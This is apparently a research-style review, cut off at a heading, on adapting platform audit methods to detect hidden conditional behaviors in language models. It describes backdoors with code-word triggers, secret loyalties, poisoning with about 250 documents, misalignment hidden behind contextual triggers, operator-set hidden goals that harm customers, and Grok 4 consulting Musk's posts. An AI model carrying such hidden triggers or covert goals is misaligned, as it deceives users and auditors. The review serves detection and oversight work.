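# Using platform audit methods to find hidden conditional behaviors in language models

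## Hidden conditional behaviors and the audits built for platforms

A language model can behave one way for most people most of the time and differently under a particular condition. Individual users would have trouble noticing, because each sees only one of the two behaviors. Researchers who study search engines, social media feeds and online advertising have faced a similar problem since about 2012, and have developed ways to test those systems from outside, called algorithm audits. How well these methods work on language models is an open question.

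In one example of hidden conditional behavior, from July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had just released, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and demanding a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of Musk's posts, and its answer was "Israel". When Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok exceeded the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. Its system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message, did not mention Musk. A few days later, xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said.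 The company then added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

A *trigger* is the condition that switches a behavior on. For Grok, it was roughly a request for the model's own opinion on a disputed matter. A *hidden conditional behavior* is something a model does only when a trigger is present and that nobody has disclosed to its users or auditors. Grok's searches qualify, although the displayed reasoning revealed them; in a product without that display, users would have seen only the one-word answer. A *candidate trigger* is a condition that an auditor has decided to test, as Willison did with the two wordings.

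A trigger does not always produce the behavior. Willison knew of three runs in which Grok searched for Musk's views and one in which it looked up its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The *activation rate* is the share of responses that show the behavior when the trigger is present. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) computes it as r = k/n, where n is the number of test conversations that contain the trigger and k is the number of those that a *judge* (sometimes a person, but usually another language model) labels as showing the behavior. The same fraction should be close to zero in conversations without the trigger. Four anecdotes from people who were looking for the effect are not enough to estimate Grok's rate. The rate matters in practice because, if it is 10%, a tester who finds exactly the right prompt and tries it once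 has a 90% chance of missing the behavior.

### Where the behaviors come from

Some hidden conditional behaviors exist because someone installed them. A backdoor ties a fixed trigger, such as a code word, to a fixed response, and the model behaves normally otherwise. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data are enough to install one in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training against provocative inputs can hide a backdoor rather than remove it. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organization. This is broader than a backdoor because the conditions can be flexible and nobody has to fix the means in advance. Researchers also install hidden behaviors so that they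 can score an audit against a known answer. The term *planted behavior* here refers to those.

A hidden behavior can be installed without training the model. Developers already train models to rank the system prompt above the user's requests, so a business that deploys someone else's model can steer it with instructions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies assistants whose operator has set a hidden goal aimed at vulnerable customers. The operator is the system's owner, not an intruder, and the assistant harms customers through fluent advice. This setting is fairly common, since third-party chatbot plugins run on more than 10,000 websites, many of them for customer service.

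Training can also produce a conditional behavior that nobody wanted. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The company had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors during that training. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response in other modes. A feedback loop in training also spread the habit to those other modes, which is probably part of why people noticed it.

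Attempts to repair a model can have a similar and more worrying effect. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave across unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies:

- mixing the bad data with harmless data
- training afterwards on examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct
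- "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks

Each of the three could appear to succeed under standard evaluation while leaving the same broad misbehavior in place behind a contextual trigger. The paper adds that such triggers are hard to predict or list in advance. This makes them hard for an auditor to find, and the developer may not know them either, in which case asking the company, or compelling it to answer, would not help.

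Finally, a company may adapt its product to the user or the conversation without saying so. In September 2025 The Decoder reported that ChatGPT was sending emotional or personal messages to a stricter model without notifying users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. The switch applies to single messages, and ChatGPT names the active model if a user asks. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reports that OpenAI had announced such forwarding in an earlier blog post, for cases of "acute stress". The general plan was therefore public, but users were not told when it applied to them or given a clear account of how emotional a message had to be. This is a borderline case of hidden behavior, but a useful one because the switch belongs to the *chat interface*, the consumer product with its own instructions, tools, memory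 and filters around the model. A researcher who queries a single model through the *API*, the programming interface for software, would probably never encounter it.

Outputs alone rarely show which of these origins a behavior has. Willison guessed that Grok's searches were unintended, and xAI's explanation fits that guess, but the searches would have looked the same if someone had deliberately trained Grok to do them.

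### Where the trigger sits

For planning an audit, the location of the trigger matters more than its origin, because the location determines what the auditor has to vary.

| Where the trigger sits | Examples | What the auditor has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or topic | Grok 4 asked for its own opinion; ChatGPT's switch on emotional messages | The text of the prompt |
| Who the user is | An assistant that steers customers who seem vulnerable | Stated or implied facts about the user |
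| Account history | A video feed that follows past viewing; a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations | What the account did before the test |
| Date or deployment setting | ChatGPT's Nerdy personality; a behavior that starts in a given year | Time, product, settings, system prompt |
| Secret passphrase | A backdoor with a code word | Unknown to anyone but the installer |

An auditor can list plausible triggers for every row except the last, but those triggers may combine several conditions. Grok's trigger required a disputed topic and a particular wording, and the secret-loyalty models of Lamerton and Roger required a user with extreme views and a politician whom those views would favor.

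An auditor who varies one attribute at a time will underestimate a behavior that is strongest for a combination of attributes. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, describes Joy Buolamwini's 2018 study of commercial face-analysis systems. One system, Face++, had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Comparing the systems' errors by gender alone or skin tone alone showed much smaller disparities, because it averaged darker-skinned women with other groups.

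### Why outsiders audit platforms without cooperation

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) makes the case for outside audits, starting with an airline reservation system. American Airlines built SABRE with IBM and let travel agents use it to book flights on many airlines. American's employees learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the company arranged for that flight to be one of its own. The airline's president testified to Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984, US regulators ordered operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

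Internet platforms guard their algorithms as trade secrets. One legitimate reason is that publishing them would also help spammers. Platforms have less legitimate reasons too, and Sandvig and colleagues expected organized corporate opposition to audits, "particularly so from the guilty". Platforms can also run experiments on themselves. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that randomized experiments by platforms give the strongest evidence about cause and effect, but are rare and happen at the platform's discretion.

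Disclosure would not solve the problem. Sandvig and colleagues point out that no one will find a line of code that reads "if the user is not white, discriminate". The behavior arises from the algorithm together with its data, and some algorithms may misbehave only with a particular dataset. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that assembles its feed, but the release has gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the roughly 615,000 lines of code determine what users see and found 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the least open to inspection.

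Most auditors run *black-box audits*, in which they see only a system's inputs and outputs, not its code, weights or training data. The US housing department developed audits of this kind in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords, and later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Those studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords or employers. An algorithm audit usually targets one company, so it is closer to an investigation than a survey.

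Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what the platform showed them, or collect records of it, without changing anything. In a scraping audit, they send the platform repeated automated requests without posing as users. In a sock puppet audit, programs impersonate users, typically through false accounts. A crowdsourced or collaborative audit replaces those programs with paid or volunteer testers. Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, largely because US computer-misuse law made automated access risky.

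Two of their remarks describe problems that also arise with hidden triggers. A sample of users that leaves out the relevant group will not reveal how the platform treats that group. An audit also needs more tests when several variables may matter and the auditor does not know what kind of misbehavior to expect, as is normal with a language model.

Bandy drew on this scheme seven years later but used five slightly different categories: code audits, direct scrapes, sock puppets, carrier puppets and crowdsourcing. The noninvasive user audit is no longer a separate type. A carrier puppet is a simulated user whose actions affect the real system and may affect real people, as when researchers buy advertisements to see who receives them. According to the review's tables, 30 of the 62 studies used direct scrapes, 16 crowdsourcing, 12 sock puppets, 4 code audits and 3 carrier puppets, with three studies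 combining two methods. The field has grown since then. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) reviewed 176 audits, and Bekavac and Mayer note that only one of those inspected source code.

The direct scrape, the most common design in Bandy's review, is also the closest to how people ordinarily test language models, by sending prompts through an API with no user behind them. It suits triggers in the wording of the prompt. The other rows of the table above call for one of three designs, which borrow from both lists:

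- *Simulated user accounts* are sock puppets under a plainer name. Researchers run accounts that behave like users, build up a history for each, and record what the system returns.
- A *paired-profile comparison* presents the system with two users or prompts that are the same except for one attribute, and attributes any difference beyond chance to that attribute. It is the logic of the résumé studies, and researchers can apply it to simulated accounts or to bare prompts.
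- In *data donation*, real users hand over records of what a system showed or told them. It descends from the noninvasive user audit, with exports and browser plug-ins in place of unreliable memories.

### What carries over to language models

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) quotes the European Union's Digital Services Act, which defines a recommender system as an automated system that suggests specific information to users or sets its order and prominence. Such a system sorts, filters and selects existing items into a list, and an auditor can compare two lists by counting the items they share. A language model writes new text, and two answers may have the same meaning without sharing a sentence. An auditor therefore needs a judge to compare them, and the judge can make errors. When Lamerton and Roger checked their judge against hand labels on 50 conversations,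 it agreed with the labels on 90%, and in all five disagreements it had identified the behavior where a human had not.

A language model's answers also vary from run to run. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), which applies the sock puppet approach to chatbots to study how companies moderate them around elections, argues that this unreliability calls for many repeated tests. Auditors need to know the *noise floor*, the amount by which two responses differ when nothing about the user or the prompt has changed. Without it, they cannot tell whether a difference comes from a trigger or from chance. Platform auditors have a milder version of the same problem.

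Language models are easier to test in another respect. A recommender learns from each visit, so measuring it changes what it recommends next. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer, 2024) used six simulated profiles to study YouTube's recommendations about abortion. Four of the profiles first had to build a history of between 70 and 130 videos each, because earlier work suggested that personalization starts only after about 22. The bots then never watched the same video twice, since a second viewing would have produced a different list of recommendations. An auditor of a language model can usually send the same prompt a thousand times, each in a new conversation that carries nothing over, then change one word and repeat the test.

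This advantage shrinks in a chat interface with memory switched on, because account history can again affect the responses. Lahsaini and colleagues avoided YouTube's official API because it returns suggestions without personalization, and an auditor who wants to study a chatbot's memory has the same reason to use the consumer product. Neither kind of product is a single algorithm. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six YouTube features that recommend content, each a separate technical product, and a chatbot may likewise combine a router, a system prompt, a search tool and one or more models.

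Platforms and language models are also merging. X now uses Grok to label posts for its feed, and Bekavac and Mayer point out that an auditor who reruns the model on the same post may get a different label.

The largest difference between auditing a platform and auditing a language model is the range of inputs that might trigger a hidden behavior. Platform auditors have mostly varied a short list of things they had reason to suspect, such as race, sex, location or viewing history, even though a search engine accepts any text. In a language model, the trigger may be any string of words, in any language, at any point in a long conversation. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a five-token passphrase could take about 3 × 10²³ forms.

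## Simulated user accounts

An auditor can start with the kinds of users a system might treat differently, rather than search all possible text for triggers. Simulated accounts for these users can include triggers that a bare prompt cannot, such as a declared age or a month of past activity.

### Building and retiring an account

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested whether controls such as YouTube's "Not interested" button work. Their procedure is typical of the design:

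1. They created 35 simulated users for each of four topics. Each one had its own Google account, and all had the same birth date, no stated gender and a gender-neutral name.
2. They ran all 35 at the same time from one data-center region, each with its own IP address, so that neither timing nor location could explain a difference.
3. Each simulated user built a history by watching 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each.
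4. Each then repeated one assigned action 40 times, such as clicking "Not interested". A control group only refreshed the homepage. Every group had watched the same five lists of videos, one list per account, so the groups differed only in the assigned action.
5. The program recorded the top ten recommendations before the history, after it, and after the assigned action.
6. At the end it cleared the account's YouTube activity.

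"Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average. In the control group, where accounts only refreshed, the share of political-left videos rose from 20% to 34%, which was not statistically significant. With five accounts and ten recommendations each, that is a rise from 10 videos to 17. Without a control group, an auditor could easily mistake a change of this size for an effect of the treatment.

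### Carry-over between measurements

Carry-over occurs when one measurement affects the next. Auditors handle it by resetting accounts or by using each account only once. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) created more than 150 Google accounts and reset them by clearing the watch history between experiments. They then checked that the first new recommendations showed no sign of the topics watched before.

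Clearing an account may not always work so well. Liu and colleagues tested several actions, including deleting the watched videos from the account's history. For three of their topics, this reduced the topic's share of the homepage to 4% or less, but for antitheism the share only fell from 32% to 24%. The samples are small, and the full clean-up at the end of each run removed more than the watch history. Still, the result is a reason to prefer fresh accounts when an auditor can get enough of them. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), a YouTube audit in Kyrgyzstan, used each simulated user once, in an isolated browser container, to prevent carry-over.

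Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long past viewing affects recommendations. Their bots watched the videos in a heavy far-right consumer's history, then switched to moderate ones. YouTube's sidebar recommendations lost their far-right lean within about 30 moderate videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. The homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones, and it changed more slowly when the earlier history was longer. An auditor who checked only the sidebar could therefore have concluded too early that the history no longer had an effect.

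### Separating the user's choices from the system's

An account's recommendations depend partly on its user's past choices. If a user watches more and more partisan videos, the cause may be the recommender or the user's own preferences. Real users' viewing records show what people watched, but not what they would have watched without recommendations. Bots that blindly follow recommendations show where the recommender leads, but provide no real person's choices for comparison.

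Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined real viewing histories with bots. They took the histories from a US panel of 87,988 people and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same data on all four. The control bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three, the "counterfactual bots", each followed a different rule: always take the top sidebar video, take a random sidebar video, or take a random homepage video. They measured the person's own preference by subtracting the partisanship of a counterfactual bot's videos from that of the control bot's videos.

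For 125 such histories, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material on average than the real people had. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and widest for the heaviest far-right viewers, whose viewing YouTube's recommendations would, if anything, have moderated. The finding applies only to YouTube after its 2019 changes, and the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days, which may have affected the recommendations. Auditors of hidden behavior can use the same design, in which bots share a history and then split, because any later difference beyond chance must come from what happened after the split.

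### The audit of X

The histories in that experiment came from real people, so an auditor could not change a person's age and leave everything else alone. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* solves this by having a language model operate the accounts. Its target quantity is

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here S is a signal the platform can see, such as a declared age, and s₀ and s₁ are two of its values. Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed. The policy π is the account's rule for reacting to posts, and E is the average over many runs. Importantly, π is the same on both sides. Many earlier audits gave their "young" and "old" accounts different scripts, so a difference in the feeds could have come from the declared age or from how the accounts reacted to posts.

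The rule is fixed, but the clicks it produces can vary. If X shows an "older" account different posts, the account will react to different things, which may change its feed further. The formula counts all of these changes as the platform's response.

The researchers wrote 14 personas, with demographics drawn from US Census data and political views from a Pew Research Center typology. GPT-4o received a persona and one post at a time, and chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona had a baseline version and three variants that each changed one signal: location (through the IP address), age (through the birth date given at registration) or gender (through the display name). One persona, for example, was a right-leaning man in Arizona aged between 30 and 49. One variant appeared to be in Texas, another appeared to be over 65, and the third had a woman's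 name, but GPT-4o played the original man in all three.

The plan was for 1,120 accounts, 20 for each version of each persona. Many failed X's verification at registration, and 826 ran, or about 15 per version. They browsed from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28 and recorded more than 200,000 posts shown to them. Their behavior stayed nearly constant across all four conditions, with active reactions to between 62.5% and 63.7% of posts.

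Each account read both the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Toxic posts were 39% more common in For You, polarizing posts 32% and right-leaning posts 23%, while left-leaning posts showed no significant change. The figure for toxic posts is an average of two very different groups. For left-leaning personas the increase was 80%, and for right-leaning ones there was no significant change. (These are relative increases. Toxic posts made up only 3.9% of the Following feed.)

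The changed signals show even more clearly that averages can hide effects. The outcome was the difference between the two feeds in the share of a given kind of post. Three signals and six kinds of post gave 18 estimates averaged over all personas, and two were significant at the 5% level. An older age went with 0.8 percentage points more toxic content, and a more urban location with 1.6 points less polarizing content. Neither estimate remained significant after correction for the number of tests. An auditor who looked only at these averages would have reported that age, gender and location hardly affect what X shows.

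The effects within personas differed in size and direction. For all six kinds of post, the paper rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona. Of 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. Perhaps half of the 26 are therefore noise, but these cannot be identified from the data. The paper rightly calls this part of its analysis exploratory. It provides fairly good evidence that X's response depends on the kind of user, but weak evidence about any one persona.

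An average effect can also hide a trigger in a language model. If a woman's name raised some behavior by 10 percentage points for one persona out of 14 and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be about 0.7 points. If it raised the behavior for some personas and lowered it for others, the average could be zero. Auditors therefore need to choose in advance which subgroups to analyze separately and run enough accounts in each.

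The audit also seems to include an accidental check on noise. One persona's location was "changed" from one place in California to another, but the researchers set locations by state, so the location X received probably stayed the same. Deliberately labeling some accounts as changed without changing anything would show how often chance alone looks like an effect.

### What a chatbot account exposes

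A chatbot can respond to many of the same signals as a feed, plus some that feeds do not have.

| What the account exposes | How an auditor can vary it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Display name | A name can suggest ethnicity and age as well as gender |
| Location | IP address | Local search results may change too |
| Subscription | Free or paid plan | Plans may come with different models |
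| Custom instructions | A text field in the settings | They apply to every chat, so they cannot show what the system would remember by itself |
| Saved memories | Earlier conversations | The system decides what to store |
| Past chats | Earlier conversations | The user may not know which chats the system draws on |

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested the combined effect of these factors. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and sent the same prompts to the underlying models through the API, with no user attached. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the API responses and 35% of the responses to real users. Personalization probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) suggests that the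 chat product itself also affects responses.

Wang and colleagues also built three kinds of simulated user by putting extra text before the prompt: a random stranger's past chats, the past chats most relevant to the question, or a short description of a person. Both kinds of chat history produced less varied recommendations than real users received, while the short descriptions tended to produce more varied ones. These comparisons do not show that a simulated user gets the same answers as the real person it stands for. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) similarly complain in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that most evaluations of personalization rely on synthetic data and that it remains unclear how well the systems work for real users.

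Simulated users can elicit responses that don't appear when the model is prompted without a user. On 23% of 514 multiple-choice knowledge questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one of ten simulated users with a chat history an answer it had not given in ten runs without a user. Ten more runs without a user would also have produced some new answers, so 23% overstates the effect of the histories.

### A memory experiment

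Memory is the account feature that most resembles a viewing history. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT forms memories either when the user asks it to remember something or when the system selects information likely to be useful later. A hidden behavior could depend on either kind of memory. For example, a chatbot could give different financial advice to someone who had mentioned gambling debts weeks earlier.

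Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT using three new accounts. One built up memories of Republican-leaning views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, one built up memories of Democratic-leaning views on the same topics, and the third had memory switched off. The researchers then asked eight questions from each account in new chats, such as "What are 3 things we can do to improve America?" The answers leaned toward the views in memory. For example, answers to the Republican account mentioned keeping wealth within communities and supporting local businesses, while answers to the Democratic account mentioned expanding diversity programs.

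Getting the views into ChatGPT's memory was harder than expected. ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated the statements up to ten times. Discussing the views at length worked for the Democratic account, but 20 messages against diversity programs did not get that view stored for the Republican account, so the researchers told ChatGPT to remember it. The two accounts therefore had different kinds of history as well as different opinions. The X audit was designed to avoid this mixing of signal and behavior.

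The study also had no estimate of how much answers vary between identical runs. It asked six of the eight questions only once per condition, so this variation could explain some of the differences. Measured by word overlap, the answers given to the two accounts with opposed memories had an average similarity of 0.24. That is about the same as the 0.23 between answers when the same Republican views were delivered through memory and through custom instructions. One account also got answers in a different format, possibly because OpenAI was introducing a new style to some accounts before others. With one account per condition, an auditor cannot separate such a rollout from an effect of memory.

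A stronger experiment would use four groups of new accounts, with several accounts in each, all opened in the same period on the same plan:

| | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier chats contain the candidate trigger | a | b |
| Earlier chats are neutral | c | d |

Each letter stands for the share of later responses that show the behavior, and the effect of remembering the trigger is (a − b) − (c − d). If the shares are 18%, 2%, 3% and 2%, the effect is 15 percentage points. The memory-off groups measure how often the behavior appears without memory. The neutral chats are needed because any remembered text might change an answer. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with the user too readily), used neutral text and bare demographic facts as controls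 for the same reason.

The experiment would start with the seed conversations, which should follow a fixed script regardless of what the chatbot replies. The auditor would then record whether the trigger appears in the list of saved memories. If it doesn't, the auditor could tell the chatbot to remember it, but the experiment would then test a fact the user asked to have stored rather than one the system picked up by itself. Waiting before the test gives the product time to process the chats. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), an audit of how ChatGPT and Replika handle dead users' data, seeded six accounts with invented names, hobbies and card numbers, and waited a day before asking its questions.

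The auditor then sends the probes, each in a fresh chat and with the same wording in all four groups. The probes should include ordinary requests and questions on which a chatbot might flatter or mirror the user. Researchers observed both behaviors in a two-week study of 38 people reported by MIT News. Probes can affect later answers even across fresh chats, because a probe can enter memory. The auditor should therefore send only a few probes from each account, in random order, before retiring it. Waiting for the system to forget is not a safe alternative, because deployed memory systems tend to keep what they have. For the same reason, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) instructs its test models to keep earlier entries about a user unless a new message contradicts them.

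The last question to each account should test whether the model can recall the seeded fact, because asking earlier would put the trigger back into the account's recent history. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), four models with no conversation history passed fewer than 3% of 1,000 such recall questions, so a correct answer is good evidence that memory was working. If the model fails the question, the absence of the hidden behavior in that account is little evidence that the model lacks it.

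A judge then compares responses from the groups. *ConMem* (2026) gives the judge one response generated with a memory and one without, and the judge decides whether the memory changed the answer and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky. Because that judge sees the memory, it may find influence where there is none. A second judge, not told which group each response came from, would help catch this.

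### Simulated users in conversation

Other chatbot audits simulate a user without giving that user an account. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play people with one of five psychological vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated person wanted one of six things, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Running each combination three times on each of nine target models produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation for concerning behavior from 1 to 10.

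The scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they tended to rise as a conversation went on. Simulated healthy users with the same six aims got significantly less concerning responses. As on X, some effects appeared only in combination. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder mostly got safe answers, except when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with risky actions.

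The simulated user had instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot toward a failure, adapting its messages along the way. In the X audit's terms, the signal and the policy changed together. The study can therefore show that certain conversations go badly, but not that a chatbot would answer the same message differently if it had evidence that the sender had psychosis. The choice of simulator may matter too. When GPT-5 replaced the Claude models as both user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score as a target rose from 1.02 to 1.9, though it was still the safest model.

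The automated ratings are reasonably reliable. For single exchanges, they correlated with clinicians' ratings at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 correlation between the clinicians' own ratings. The clinicians also found the simulated users believable, rating only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial.

### Which triggers simulated accounts can reach

Simulated accounts are best suited to finding triggers that depend on who the user is or what the account has done. They can also test location, subscription and product settings, and an auditor who keeps some accounts running for months can watch for a behavior that starts on a certain date. Simulated accounts are a poor way to look for a secret passphrase, because a simulated user would type it only by luck. Very long histories are also hard to imitate. All the accounts in the X audit were new, and according to the paper, X may weight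 profile details differently for established users. A platform can also distort the results by recognizing or blocking fake accounts.

The more basic limit is that simulated accounts can reveal only how a system treats the users somebody thought to simulate. Drawing personas at random from population data can still miss large groups. None of the 14 personas in the X audit fell into the "Stressed Sideliners", one of nine groups in the Pew typology it used, made up of people with little interest in politics who account for 15% of American adults. Findings from other audits can suggest users to try. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with beliefs expressed by women 19 percentage points more often than with those expressed by men. The paper treats this as exploratory because several of its groups were small, but gender combined with a stated belief is a reasonable candidate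 trigger.

Fieldwork is slower but can find kinds of users that no dataset would suggest. Before Escher and colleagues built any accounts, team members spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, where parents suspected that YouTube was drawing their children toward Russian. The researchers then simulated such children. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to see fewer Kyrgyz recommendations while browsing than new accounts with no history, an unexpected result for a system that follows its users' interests. When the researchers repeated the audit in Algeria, they expected French to have the role that Russian had in Bishkek, but YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. They could not interpret this result because they did not know what Algerian families worried about.

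## Paired comparisons that change one thing about the user

Fieldwork and earlier audits can suggest which users to test. Once auditors have a candidate trigger, they can test it with a paired-profile comparison, in which they make the same request twice, change one fact about the user, and compare the responses.

A paired comparison estimates how the system would have treated the same user if one fact about them had been different. Nobody can observe both treatments of one real person at the same moment, so the auditor builds two versions of the user. The hard parts are making sure that only that fact differs and working out how much the results would differ by chance alone.

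### Identical pairs and the noise floor

Google can return different results to two people for reasons that have nothing to do with either of them. The search index changes, data centers hold slightly different copies of it, and the company runs experiments on some of its traffic. Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, accounted for this by adding a duplicate account to every experiment. To test whether gender affected results, they created a male account, an "other" account and two identical female accounts. All four sent the same 120 queries at the same time every day for a week. Any difference between the two female accounts' results was noise. The male account's results counted as personalized only if they differed from a female account's by more than the two female accounts' results differed from each other.

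Only two user features had effects above the noise floor. Being logged in changed the order of results, and the location of the user's IP address typically changed about one result in ten. The researchers found no measurable difference from gender, age, browser, or the histories they built by searching, clicking and browsing like members of various demographic groups.

The same subtraction works for real users. Hannak and colleagues had 200 people run 80 searches each through a proxy server, which also sent each query from two fresh accounts. The users' results differed from a fresh account's more often than the two fresh accounts' results differed from each other. The difference between these rates, 11.7 percentage points, is the personalization. It was clear for real users, although almost none of the features tested on artificial accounts had any effect. Much of the personalization concerned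 places, such as store branches in different cities.

*Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* (2018), a study by Google's competitor DuckDuckGo, shows what can go wrong without an identical pair. It compared the results that 76 people received for the same Google searches. For "vaccinations", 70 of them each got a results page that nobody else got. DuckDuckGo interpreted the variation as a filter bubble, reasoning that nearly everyone would otherwise see the same results. But the results varied about as much when people were logged out and browsing privately, as you would expect if much of the variation had little to do with the person. According to Search Engine Land, Google replied that it personalizes very little and that location and language explain such differences. If each participant had sent every search twice at the same moment, DuckDuckGo could have measured how much results vary for a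 single person.

The noise floor also depends on what the auditor measures. In one test in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of the Google study, two identically configured browsers received nearly identical sets of results, with an overlap of 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the results was less stable, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Similarly, whether a language model refuses a request is likely to vary less from run to run than the wording of its response.

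### Random assignment and the permutation test

Online advertising is harder to test than search because advertisers keep changing their behavior and simulated users draw on the same limited pool of ads. The observations are therefore not independent, as many statistical tests assume. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built a tool called AdFisher that does without this assumption. One of their experiments tested whether the gender selected in Google's ad settings changed the ads that job seekers saw:

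1. AdFisher started ten fresh browsers at a time and randomly set five to female and five to male.
2. All ten visited 100 employment websites, then collected ads from the Times of India's site.
3. AdFisher repeated this for 100 blocks of ten browsers, or 1,000 simulated users.
4. Using the data from 900 of them, it trained a classifier to guess a user's gender setting from the ads.
5. It tested the classifier on the other 100. The classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.
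6. It shuffled the gender labels within each block, a million times, and recomputed the accuracy each time. The p-value is essentially the share of shuffles that matched or beat the accuracy with the real labels.

The last step is a permutation test, which works because the assignment was random. If gender had no effect, the real labels would be one of many equally likely labelings. For example, a block of ten can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so a perfect separation within a single block would have a p-value of 1/252, or 0.004. The p-value for the whole gender experiment was below 0.00005.

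Most of the difference came from two ads for a coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000. The male group saw them 1,852 times and the female group 318 times. Datta and colleagues could not determine whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. They first ran the experiment in May 2014. When they repeated it in July, the two ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to the male group, but AdFisher no longer detected a significant difference. A failed repeat therefore doesn't show that a behavior never existed, since it may have become rare. Partly for this reason, Datta and colleagues claim that the effects they detect are probably real, but they don't claim to detect every effect.

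The classifier is the most useful part of the design for finding hidden behaviors, because the auditor has to choose a candidate trigger but doesn't have to specify the behavior. For example, when AdFisher's simulated users visited websites about substance abuse, the classifier picked out ads for a rehabilitation center without being programmed to look for them.

An auditor could train a similar classifier on a language model's responses to prompts with and without a trigger. But the responses may repeat the trigger. If a user asks for code for a company in Tibet, the model may put "Tibet" in a comment, and the classifier could tell the groups apart even if the code were equally good. The auditor would need to remove such words first, and then check whether the remaining differences matter.

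### Harmless changes that alter the answer

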